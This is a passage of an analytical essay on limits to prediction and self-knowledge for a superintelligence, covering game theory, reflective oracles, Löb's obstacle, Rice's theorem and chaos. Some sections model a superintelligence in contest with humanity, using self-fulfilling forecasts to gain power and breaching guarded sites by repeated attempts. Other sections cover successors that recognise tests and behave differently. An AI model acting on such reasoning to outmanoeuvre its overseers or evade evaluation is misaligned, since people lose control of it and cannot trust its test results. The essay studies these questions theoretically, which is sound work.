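However, there may be a shortcut for a particular predictor. For example, an opponent can beat a program that always repeats the last digit without running it. The time hierarchy theorem shows only that no shortcut works for every program. An opponent can also choose at random instead of trying to duplicate the predictions. Scriven notes that this reduces the predictor's chance of being right to one in n if there are n options. Legg cites a proof by V'yugin that an efficient randomised procedure can, with high probability, produce sequences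 that no computable forecasting system predicts. But an opponent who chooses at random has to take whichever option comes up, however bad it is.

The easiest way to beat a superior predictor is to learn its prediction and then act differently. Ismael's box could defeat the most powerful computer in the world with little more than a switch, provided that it received the prediction in time. Weaker opponents would therefore do better to put their effort into spying than into simulation.

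### When can a public prediction be right?

Revealing a prediction doesn't always make it false. Suppose a pollster announces that a share p of voters will support a proposal. Some supporters stay home if victory looks safe, so the actual share is 0.9 − 0.5p.

| Announced share | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 |

The pollster has to announce a number that will still be right after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a number a *fixed point*. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.5p gives 1.5p = 0.9, so p = 0.6.

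She can find this number without knowing the formula if she has time to publish several polls and voters react to the latest one. If she first announces 0.5, the next poll shows 0.65. If she announces 0.65, the next shows 0.575, and announcing that leads to 0.6125. Each error is half the previous one, so the announcements approach 0.6.

A fixed point like this exists whenever the actual share varies continuously with the announced share. If the pollster announces 0, the actual share can't be lower, and if she announces 1, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some announcement from 0 to 1. There is no fixed point for a contrarian with a yes-or-no choice, because he does the opposite of whichever answer she announces and she can't announce anything in between.

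Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in believing that predictions which affect what they predict will generally have no solution. They treat a "fatalist" agent, who always does what someone has predicted, as an exception. But there are only four fixed rules for responding to a yes-or-no prediction about an act: obey the prediction, defy it, always do the act, or never do it. Only defiance leaves the predictor without a correct announcement. Even if we set aside the two rules that ignore the prediction, obedience still has a solution. For quantities that respond continuously to the prediction, such as vote shares, a solution always exists.

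Scriven may have missed this too. He says a contrarian can defeat statistical predictions by choosing from some group of options (100 − r)% of the time when the predictor says r%. But if the predictor says 50%, the contrarian will choose from that group 50% of the time, and the prediction will be correct. To avoid this, the contrarian needs a rule that jumps, such as always choosing from the group when the prediction is below 50% and never when it is 50% or higher.

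There can also be several fixed points. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they may all withdraw their money and make it fail, and if they believe it is sound, they may leave their money there and keep it sound. A trusted forecaster could announce either outcome and be right. Ismael makes a similar point with an oracle asked whether the answer it is about to display is "yes". Displaying "yes" makes that answer correct, so the oracle can give it without first finding anything out.

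If people believed a superintelligence's forecasts, and any of several forecasts would come true if announced, the superintelligence could announce the one whose outcome it preferred. Publishing predictions might then give it more power than keeping them secret.

### What does secrecy cost?

Suppose instead that the machine keeps its predictions secret because its opponents would defy them. Its forecasts can then be as accurate as its information and computing power allow, as long as nobody duplicates or steals them. But it can't use them to warn allies if its opponents might overhear, or to deter an attack by telling the attackers it knows their plans. It can still prove its skill by sealing a forecast in an envelope and opening it after the event.

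But a prediction is of little use in a contest unless the machine acts on it, and some philosophers have argued that acting on a prediction reveals it. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent never says "I think you will have another serious accident", but the driver infers it, and may take more care and prove the agent wrong. Traders in financial markets also watch what others buy and sell. An investor who expects a company's share price to rise and buys many shares is likely to push up the price, and other traders will notice.

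But acting on a prediction can defeat it only if the opponent sees the action, infers the prediction from it and still has time to do something else. If the thief breaks into one of the two vaults at midnight, the guard learns where the thief expected the gold to be, but too late to move it. A general who sends an army towards the south pass in daylight runs a greater risk, because the enemy may have a day or two to respond.

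An action may reveal little even if the opponent sees it. A choice among four actions can reveal at most two bits about the prediction behind it, however detailed the prediction. If many predictions would have led to the same action, the opponent may not learn which of them to defy. Some actions work even if the opponent understands them completely. If the general has enough troops to block both passes, it doesn't matter that the enemy can see them. Opponents who meet repeatedly are harder to deceive, since they can look for patterns in past actions.

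A fast machine could also wait until its opponent can no longer change course before making its prediction. Rummens and Cuypers object that a forecast made at the last moment is hardly a prediction. This is a fair point about the meaning of the word, but a moment's notice may be enough in a contest. A machine that can react in a millisecond gains something from knowing what its opponent will do in the next tenth of a second, and a human opponent would have no time to defy the prediction even after seeing it.

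## Can a superintelligence predict opponents who reason about it?

Ismael's box can defy a prediction only after receiving it. An opponent who never learns the superintelligence's prediction can instead defend against it by choosing at random.

The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins a unit if the coins match and loses a unit if they differ. Suppose the other player chooses at random but shows heads 60% of the time. A perfect pattern-finder playing as the matcher will show heads every round, win 60% of the rounds, and gain an average of 0.2 units a round. An opponent with a fixed habit, such as switching sides after every loss, will lose every round once the matcher has spotted it. But if the opponent tosses a fair coin, the matcher wins half the rounds on average whichever side it shows,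 so a superintelligence would do no better than any other player.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that a defence of this kind exists in every two-player game with finitely many strategies in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let V(p, q) be the average payment to the first player when the two sides choose among their strategies with probabilities p and q. Then

max over p of min over q of V(p, q) = min over q of max over p of V(p, q)

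The left side is the highest expected payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows p and replies optimally. The right side is the lowest expected payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The two sides are equal by von Neumann's minimax theorem, and their common value is called the value of the game. Each player can therefore announce their optimal probabilities in advance and still secure that value, as long as the outcome of the draw stays secret.

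The best way to randomise is sometimes to choose one option more often than another. Suppose a raider can attack one of two depots, holding 3 units and 1 unit of supplies, and a defender can guard only one. If the raider tosses a fair coin, the defender will guard the rich depot and the raider will average 0.5 units. A raider who picks the rich depot only a quarter of the time averages 0.75, whichever depot the defender guards. The defender can hold any raider to 0.75 by guarding the rich depot three-quarters of the time. Randomising well therefore limits the damage a good predictor can do, but the raider still averages less than the 3 units that an unexpected raid on the rich depot would have brought in.

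In practice the guarantee can fail. People who make up a "random" sequence in their heads may leave patterns in it. A machine that has tampered with its opponent's random number generator can win every round. Von Neumann's theorem also applies to a fixed list of strategies. If the machine has invented one that isn't on its opponent's list, the opponent's odds don't account for it and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

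### Why perfect reasoners may never learn to predict each other

If a player chooses moves by flipping a fair coin, an opponent can't predict the next move but can still know the odds. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young prove that in some games, two players can't learn each other's odds by playing repeatedly, even if both are perfectly rational.

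In Foster and Young's example, two players play matching pennies for treats instead of money. B buys A an ice cream cone if both coins show heads, and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

After ten rounds, B seems to be alternating, so A predicts tails and decides to show tails. If B is a good predictor, she foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same problem arises with any pair of definite choices, because one player always has a reason to switch. So for both to predict well, at least one of them must intend to randomise.

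But a perfectly rational player randomises only if she values both options equally. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will show heads, she will randomise only if the values she places on the four outcomes satisfy one particular equation. Ten rounds can go in only 4^10, or about a million, different ways, so with given starting beliefs she could have reached at most about a million predictions. The values she places on the outcomes, however, could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy any of those equations is zero.

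This argument, from earlier work by James Jordan, covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. Roughly, if both players learned to predict, both forecasts would be nearly right for long stretches. Neither player could then expect to gain much, because each can secure about zero by tossing a coin, and one side's gains are nearly the other's losses. But if either player strongly favoured one side of the coin, the other would foresee it and expect a large gain. Both would therefore have to randomise round after round, which can't happen for almost all tastes.

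The theorem applies to two-player games that are almost zero-sum and in which good play requires randomising among all the options. Before play begins, a small random amount from a continuous range is added to each payoff, and each player sees only their own resulting payoffs. The players learn only from each other's actions. If the added amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other. *The possible and the impossible in multi-agent learning* calls this an "uncertainty principle" and notes that repeating the game infinitely many times doesn't help. The abstract of one draft says that some player predicts badly in almost every round, but the published version says only "a positive fraction of the time".

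Since the players are already perfectly rational, a superintelligence can't avoid this result by reasoning better. But the result may not hurt it, because the theorem implies only that at least one player fails to predict, and that could always be the human. The theorem also doesn't cover a machine that reads its opponent's messages or scans her brain, because it then learns from more than her actions. Finally, the proof depends on extreme precision. It doesn't apply to a player who is willing to toss a coin when two options differ by a millionth of a cent, because she isn't perfectly rational in Foster and Young's sense. Her odds could be easy to learn, but knowing them would give the superintelligence almost no advantage.

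Average behaviour may be predictable even when the next move is not. If each player in matching pennies chooses the best reply to the other's past moves, they will play heads about half the time in the long run, and an observer could forecast that.

### What equals would need in order to predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a cruder version of the same problem, in which two programs play matching pennies, each with unlimited computing power and the other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict it, neither ever makes a move, because each has to duplicate the other's calculation, as Scriven's predictor and chooser do. Giving them a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't help, because in general it can't predict a program that uses the device itself.

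Fallenstein and colleagues solve the problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that sometimes answers at random. Given a number p and a program that outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the program will output 1 with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer randomly.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly one half, so the program has a correct probability even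 though it does the opposite of each answer.

Agents who use a reflective oracle to compare their options always play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct players who learn to predict one another. The paper also explains why this doesn't contradict Foster and Young's earlier proof. The paper's theory doesn't let chance add an arbitrary real number to the payoffs. The oracle can also influence a player's valuations enough to make two options exactly equal, which had probability zero in Foster and Young's proof.

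No computer can be a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate one, with answers that eventually come as close to the right ones as you like. However, nobody can tell how close the answers are at any given moment, which is a serious drawback for an agent that has to act by a deadline.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) builds a fuller theory on the same foundation. Unlike AIXI, its agents predict their own actions along with everything else. They never have to work through "I predict that you predict that I predict", because the oracle's answers are already consistent with one another.

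Similar agents can cooperate even when cooperating is irrational under standard game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent facing an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are incomputable. Their theory requires each agent to give some initial probability to the way the world really is, including the agent itself, and a practical approximation would probably not do this. They also note that even the ideal agents can get stuck. If an agent believes that any change in its behaviour would be a sign of disaster, it never experiments and so never finds out that it was wrong.

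The agents also all have to consult the *same* oracle. Enemies have no obvious way to arrange this, and one of them would usually have a reason not to. Copies of a single AI model come closer to meeting this condition, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that large numbers of agents built on a shared model might coordinate with very little communication. If so, the theory may apply more to how a superintelligence could manage its own copies than to how it would handle its opponents.

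### A winning strategy that no program can play

A player doesn't need to predict the opponent if one strategy wins whatever the opponent does. Michael Rabin's *Effective computability of winning strategies* (1957) describes a game in which such a strategy exists but no program can carry it out.

The game uses a program that prints whole numbers for ever without repeating any. Infinitely many numbers never appear, and the program is chosen so that no other program can list infinitely many of these missing numbers. (Emil Post had shown in 1944 that this is possible.) There are three moves:

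1. The first player names a number i.
2. The second player, who has heard i, names a number j.
3. The first player names a number k, and wins if the k-th number printed is i + j.

The second player wins whenever i + j is a missing number. Infinitely many numbers are missing, so one is always larger than i, and the second player always has a winning reply. But no program can always find one. If a program could, running it on i = 1, 2, 3 and so on would give larger and larger missing numbers. It would therefore list infinitely many of them, which no program can do.

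Anyone can follow the game's rules and check who won by running the printing program until the k-th number appears, but a superintelligence playing second can't be sure of winning every time.

The proof works only if the players have infinitely many numbers to choose from. If i can't exceed a million, some program contains a table of winning replies, just as some program answers any finite list of yes-or-no questions. Even in the infinite game, the second player can do fairly well by guessing. In Post's original construction, at most about half the numbers up to any limit ever appear, so a second player who chooses j to make i + j random over a wide enough range wins about half the time or more.

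### Ismail's no-go theorem

The economist Mehmet Ismail has a theorem that is explicitly about humans and machines. Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, shows that four assumptions can't all be true:

- **Strategic Unpredictability:** the human is free to choose a strategy other than the one the machine predicts.
- **Access to Machine's Strategy:** the human knows the machine's strategy at every point in every game.
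- **Rationality:** the human always plays a best reply to that strategy.
- **Superhuman Machine:** the machine earns more than the human in some game and never earns less in any, and in every game it is able to do at least as well as people do on average.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. With six turns, the payoffs are as follows.

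| The game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second player stops at turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| First player stops at turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second player stops at turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| First player stops at turn 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Second player stops at turn 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 8 | 7 |

At turn 6 the second player prefers 8 to 7 and stops. Knowing this, the first player prefers 6 to 5 and stops at turn 5. The same reasoning works back to turn 1, so two players who reason perfectly about each other end up with 2 and 1. In experiments, people usually continue for a while and do much better. Based on a review of these studies, Ismail estimates that people would average more than 4.3 in a game of this length.

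A machine that nearly always stopped immediately couldn't match that average, so a superhuman machine must often continue. But then a human who knows its plan can stop just before it does. Suppose they play twice, swapping seats, and the machine plans to stop only at its last turn. The human stops at turn 5 in one game and turn 4 in the other, and earns 12 in total to the machine's 8, so the machine wasn't superhuman.

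The result depends heavily on how Ismail defines "superhuman". If the machine had stopped at its first opportunity in both games, each side would have ended with 3. Losing 12 to 8 leaves the machine with 8, so a machine that cared about its own payoff would prefer that loss to the tie, even though it would fail Ismail's test. The proof also needs a game in which both players can gain by cooperating. In matching pennies, a machine could publish its strategy of playing heads with probability one half and lose nothing.

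The assumption of access would most obviously fail in a real contest, because a superintelligence at war with humanity wouldn't reveal its plans. Ismail agrees that without access the human can only respond to a guess, which may be wrong. He recommends letting selected researchers see work on superhuman machines, which seems sensible for other reasons, but seeing the research, or even the source code, isn't the same as knowing what the machine will do next. The rationality assumption is doubtful too. Ismail compares access to using a chess engine during a game, but an engine only helps someone with the computing power to run it.

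### Whom do these results protect?

These theorems apply most directly to contests between equals. Foster and Young's players are both perfectly rational, and agents who use reflective oracles reason equally well. Wolpert's theorem on inference devices rules out only mutual prediction. If two superintelligences faced each other, neither could count on predicting the other.

Limits on prediction help a weak player much less against a strong one. As *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) points out, someone playing the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. The human could also be unpredictable by choosing moves with dice, but would only lose faster, because Stockfish doesn't need to predict bad moves to beat them.

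Randomising a choice removes only the advantage an opponent would gain by predicting it. Suppose an attacker can strike one of ten equally valuable sites, and a defender always stops an attack on a site it guards. If the attacker chooses at random, its chance of success depends on how many sites the defender guards, not which ones.

| Sites guarded | Random attacks stopped | Predictable attacks stopped | Gain from prediction |
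|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 10 points |

If an attacker picks one of ten sites at random, a defender with two guards will stop only 20% of attacks, down from 100% if it could predict each target. A more intelligent defender can't raise that share by guessing better. But a defender who can guard nine sites stops 90% of attacks without predicting anything. A superintelligence with two guards would do better to stop studying the attacker and work on making guards cheaper, which no theorem about prediction rules out.

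The attacker's prospects improve if it can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If nine of ten sites are guarded, ten random attacks have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. This helps a weak attacker only if it can survive nine failures, so it helps a strong attacker more. If humans guard nine of the ten sites against a superintelligence that can make a hundred attempts, it has about a 99.997% chance of getting through at least once without predicting anything.

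## Does incomplete self-knowledge hold a superintelligence back?

Claim 5 was that a superintelligence would know itself completely and could guarantee that its successors would behave as intended. The best reply to most of the earlier theorems was that a contest requires only a finite amount of useful knowledge. That reply doesn't work here, because complete trust in one's own reasoning leads to a contradiction even for a reasoner that knows very little.

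### One sentence is enough

The set-theoretic argument against omniscience relied on the claim that there are too many truths to form a set. Lampert and Waldrop's second argument, which they call semantic, relies on only a single sentence. It assumes that everything a reasoner X believes is true, and that X believes everything provable, including whatever follows from the fact that its own beliefs are true.

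Let B be the sentence "If X believes B, then 0 = 1". A sentence that refers to itself may look like cheating, but Gödel showed how to construct such sentences in ordinary arithmetic. The argument then runs:

1. If X believes B, then B is true, because X believes only truths.
2. So if X believes B, then, if X believes B, 0 = 1. This just replaces "B is true" with what B states.
3. So if X believes B, then 0 = 1. The repeated condition adds nothing.
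4. Step 3 is B itself, so we have proved B.
5. X believes everything provable, so X believes B.
6. By steps 3 and 5, 0 = 1.

The argument doesn't depend on how many facts X knows. It applies even if X knows no history or physics, since a very weak theory of arithmetic is enough. It also applies if X is limited to a short list of useful facts, as long as X can follow a four-step proof.

The fifth step is the crucial one. The proof of B assumes that X is always right, so X can use the proof only if it accepts that assumption about itself. If X is always right but can't prove it, then B is true and X doesn't believe it, which is not a contradiction. So a mind that never makes a mistake is still possible, provided that it can't prove this about itself.

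David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a close relative, the paradox of the Knower, in 1960. One version uses the sentence "X does not know this sentence". If X knew it, it would be true, so X wouldn't know it. Therefore X doesn't know it, which makes the sentence true. But X can follow this proof too, and so comes to know the sentence, which is a contradiction. Grim's similar sentence about belief showed only that X must miss a truth. Lampert and Waldrop's version uses "if" where the Knower uses "not", so it also works against people who deny that every sentence is either true or false.

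### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved an exact limit on self-trust in 1955. Any axioms that a program could list and that are strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove S, then S" only if they also prove S itself.

The proof again uses a self-referential sentence. Let C be "If the axioms prove C, then S".

1. Suppose that the axioms prove C. Then they also prove that they prove C, because checking a proof is a finite calculation and the axioms are strong enough to reproduce it.
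2. C together with the fact that the axioms prove C gives S. So if the axioms prove C, they prove S.
3. We assumed that the axioms prove "if these axioms prove S, then S". Combined with step 2, this gives "if the axioms prove C, then S", which is C.
4. All of this reasoning can take place inside the axioms, so they do prove C. By step 2, they prove S.

For example, a mathematician who works in ZF, the usual axioms of set theory, would accept that if ZF proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true. But ZF can prove this implication only if it also proves the conjecture, which makes the implication unnecessary. Löb's theorem applied to the statement "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second theorem, which says that if axioms like ZF prove that they never prove 0 = 1, then they do prove it.

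*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once the agents they describe can form sentences like these. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem, so the inconsistency seems to come from how theorists have idealised agents, and an actual agent needn't be inconsistent in this way.

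### Handing over to a successor

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent that acts only on proof to trust a successor that does the same. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving from ZF that the action is safe, and it designs a faster successor that will follow the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent wants to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But the successor also uses ZF, so by Löb's theorem the agent can't prove this for any action unless ZF already proves that the action is safe. The agent therefore can't give general approval in advance for the successor to act on proofs that nobody has found yet. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle, and it goes back to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

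The agent could reason from a stronger system than its successor's, such as ZF plus the axiom that ZF is consistent if the successor uses ZF. This works if "safe" means that a certain program never does a certain thing. If ZF proved the program safe but the program did that thing anyway, ZF could also prove that it did from a record of the run, and so ZF would be inconsistent. But the successor then has weaker axioms than the agent, and its own successor must have weaker ones still.

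*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent rewriting its own code has the same problem, because it can't affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. The paper also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an endless series can justify switching on the next, while their powers of proof never fall below a chosen level. So the obstacle rules out the obvious way of proving a successor safe, but it doesn't rule out every way.

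To prove that a successor shares its goals, an agent also needs a precise statement of those goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent, human or artificial, may not fully understand its own goals. This difficulty is unrelated to Löb's theorem and could turn out to be harder than the one the theorem creates.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The agent could inspect its successor's program instead of trusting the successor's reasoning. But Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others lack it, then no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property.

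No program can always tell whether another program will ever output an order to launch missiles, because such a checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, we could give the checker a new program that runs P on x, suppressing P's output, and then outputs the order. The new program outputs the order if and only if P halts on x, so the checker's answer would tell us whether P halts. A similar construction works for any other property of this kind.

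Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, stresses that Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an answer for a particular program. The theorem also covers only what a program computes, not how, so it doesn't apply to properties like the number of states in a program, which anyone can count. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, since a chatbot that took a year to answer would seem less intelligent. If so, Rice's theorem alone can't show that intelligence is undecidable. But Fox adds that a property the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable for another reason.

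Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the diagonal method directly to upgrades. They imagine a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed replacement for an agent and always reaches a decision. Suppose the present agent scores 0 on some test. A candidate could run the gate on itself, then score 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate must either accept a candidate that is no better or reject one that is. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't avoid the problem. If a random gate erred at most a third of the time, another program could check every possible sequence of its coin tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the first argument rules out.

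Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad upgrade. A more useful gate accepts only upgrades that come with a proof that they are better. If its proof system is sound, it makes no false approvals, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the gate could still approve infinitely many others.

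Both guarantees can hold together if the list of candidates is finite and the score counts only what a candidate does within a fixed number of steps. The gate then runs each candidate for that number of steps. The troublesome candidate can no longer succeed, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit.

But a time limit on the test can hide a loss of ability. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each upgrade makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. The gate correctly approves each upgrade by its own standard, because the measured score rises. After five upgrades, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They also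 state that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement.

### Do the stronger conclusions follow?

Two other papers from 2026 go further. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that an agent can't certify its own generality from within, and that any plan for self-improvement that relies on such certification is "ill-posed". Majumdar defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how performance is scored, and a budget of time and computing power. To qualify, an agent has to meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness. These conditions depend only on the agent's behaviour, so Majumdar applies Rice's theorem to conclude that no program can tell, for every agent, whether it qualifies.

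The use of Rice's theorem is doubtful because the theorem is about programs that may run forever, while all of Majumdar's agents must keep to a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit and a computable score, an examiner can run the agent on all of them and calculate the result. If there are infinitely many, the examiner can often test the agent on the tasks that make up 99.9% of cases and come very close to its true average score. It might still be undecidable whether an agent just reaches the pass mark, but such a small difference would rarely affect a decision.

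Even if the theorem applies, it rules out only a procedure that judges every possible agent correctly. An agent that wants to certify itself, or the one successor it has just designed, has a much smaller problem to solve. Majumdar's more practical result is that any certificate depends on the mix of tasks the agent faces. An agent allowed to fail on up to 5% of cases loses its certificate if a task it can't do grows to 6% of cases. A superintelligence that changed the world a great deal would keep changing its own mix of tasks.

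*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers the reply that real computers are finite. It grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite system is safe, but uses a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to show that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across *all* finite systems. This is correct, but an agent with one successor to check doesn't need to cover every finite system. The agent's problem is time, because a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The agent therefore has to use knowledge of how the machine works instead of checking its states one by one.

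The paper also treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. It proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule will preserve its safety. The proof assumes that the rule would make at least one safe program unsafe, and that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, not on its code. Designers might make the first assumption false by restricting the rule, as Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges. The second assumption is odd because real self-modification edits code.

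Some systems can be given lasting certification even though their behaviour never stops changing. For example, if a program rewrites itself every day so as to print the next whole number, its behaviour changes forever, yet anyone can prove that it will never print a negative number. This is true even if the same rewriting rule would ruin some other program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but the fact that no method works for every case doesn't mean that no method works for a particular case.

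The same theorems limit anyone else who tries to verify the system, so they don't plainly favour humans.

### Would an agent hesitate to improve itself?

An agent that can't prove its successor will share its goals has a reason to hesitate to create one. On Bostrom's account, an agent judges any change by its present goals, so a brilliant successor with different goals could be worse than none.

The more the agent stands to gain from an upgrade, the less certain it needs to be that the upgrade will preserve its goals. Suppose it expects to achieve 60% of what it wants by itself, while a successor would achieve 90% if it shared the agent's goals and nothing of value to the agent otherwise. The agent should build the successor if the probability of shared goals is above 60/90, or about 67%. If the upgrade would raise its prospects only from 60% to 63%, it needs to be more than 95% sure. The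 risk also accumulates over repeated upgrades. If each has an independent 99% chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that they survive a hundred upgrades is only about 37%. A cautious agent might therefore make fewer upgrades, or keep its goals in a part of the code that upgrades don't touch.

So incomplete self-knowledge could slow self-improvement. But the agent in this example never needs a proof, because some probability short of certainty is enough to justify any upgrade that offers a real gain. Competition lowers the required probability further. If a rival is about to overtake the agent and would leave it with only 20% of what it wants, the agent should accept the larger upgrade at any probability above 22%.

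An agent could estimate these probabilities from its successor's track record. People often hand over responsibility on this basis, without proof, as when a company founder chooses a new chief executive. The agent could test its successor on many tasks, give it limited powers at first and keep the means to replace it. Tests are weaker evidence if the successor can recognise them and behave differently afterwards. Still, an agent that writes its successor's code has much more information about it than a founder has about a new chief executive.

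In any case, a proof may not be much more reliable than a test. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent must start with assumed probabilities about its environment, so its proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates. This seems right for claims such as "this action will cure the disease". It is less convincing for claims about the successor's code, which are closer to pure mathematics. But even proofs about code depend on the hardware running it correctly.

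Where proof matters, the agent can choose a design that makes it easier. For example, if a programming language requires each loop's number of repetitions to be fixed before the loop starts, and has no other way of repeating steps, then every program in it halts, and nobody has to solve the halting problem to check one. However, some useful programs can't be written in such a language. A superintelligence might write a small, checkable core to control the most dangerous actions and let the rest of the system grow without proofs, but it would then need to protect the core from the rest.

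Engineers have mostly used tests rather than proofs to check a system's changes to itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected score. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that working systems have dropped this requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on benchmarks. The paper also reports that a language model that criticises and revises its own answers may stop improving after a few rounds, and that without outside feedback its revisions can make the answers worse. Poor self-assessment does hold these systems back, but better models might judge their own work more accurately.

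### A weaker kind of self-trust

An agent can also have principled trust in its future reasoning without proving that reasoning sound. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted, and revises those probabilities as it computes longer. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that the algorithm's current probabilities come to match the probabilities it expects to assign later. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 80%, it now gives that statement a probability of about 80% or more.

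This trust has to be slightly imprecise. The sentence "My future self will give this sentence a probability below 50%" shows why. If the algorithm could suppose precisely that the future probability will be 50% or more, it would have to conclude that the sentence is false, and so disagree with its future self. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the theorem on self-trust therefore gives the algorithm only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. The future probability can then be so close to 50% that the algorithm can't tell which side it is on. Reflective oracles similarly avoid contradiction by answering at random on the borderline.

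The guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it holds only in the long run, with no general limit on how long the trust takes to become accurate. It also covers the same algorithm's later beliefs, mainly about mathematics, and not the goals of a newly designed successor. But it shows that Löb's theorem does not rule out an agent relying on its own future reasoning.

### Progress without certificates

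The best evidence that improvement can continue without proofs comes from AI research. Nobody knows how to prove that one large language model shares another's goals, yet developers have kept building better ones, including the Anthropic models that produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The evaluation group METR has published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic in October 2026.

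However, humans decided to build these successors, so this progress can't show whether an AI that cared about preserving its own goals would have taken the same risk.

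## How far ahead can any intelligence see, and does winning require it?

Nobody can predict a pinball's path for long, because its motion is chaotic. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow roughly exponentially. This limit on prediction doesn't depend on a diagonal argument, an infinite totality, or a counterpredictive agent that learns of a forecast and acts to prove it wrong. It applies to ordinary systems such as the weather.

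### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In the AI Impacts post *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how quickly the uncertainty grows on a simplified table. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks arranged in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks.

Suppose that two balls approach a disk at the same speed on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart.

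1. They hit the curved edge at slightly different places, where the surface faces directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2dL/R apart, which is 5d.

So each bounce multiplies the distance between the paths by at least 5, and after N bounces

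error ≥ 5^N × initial error

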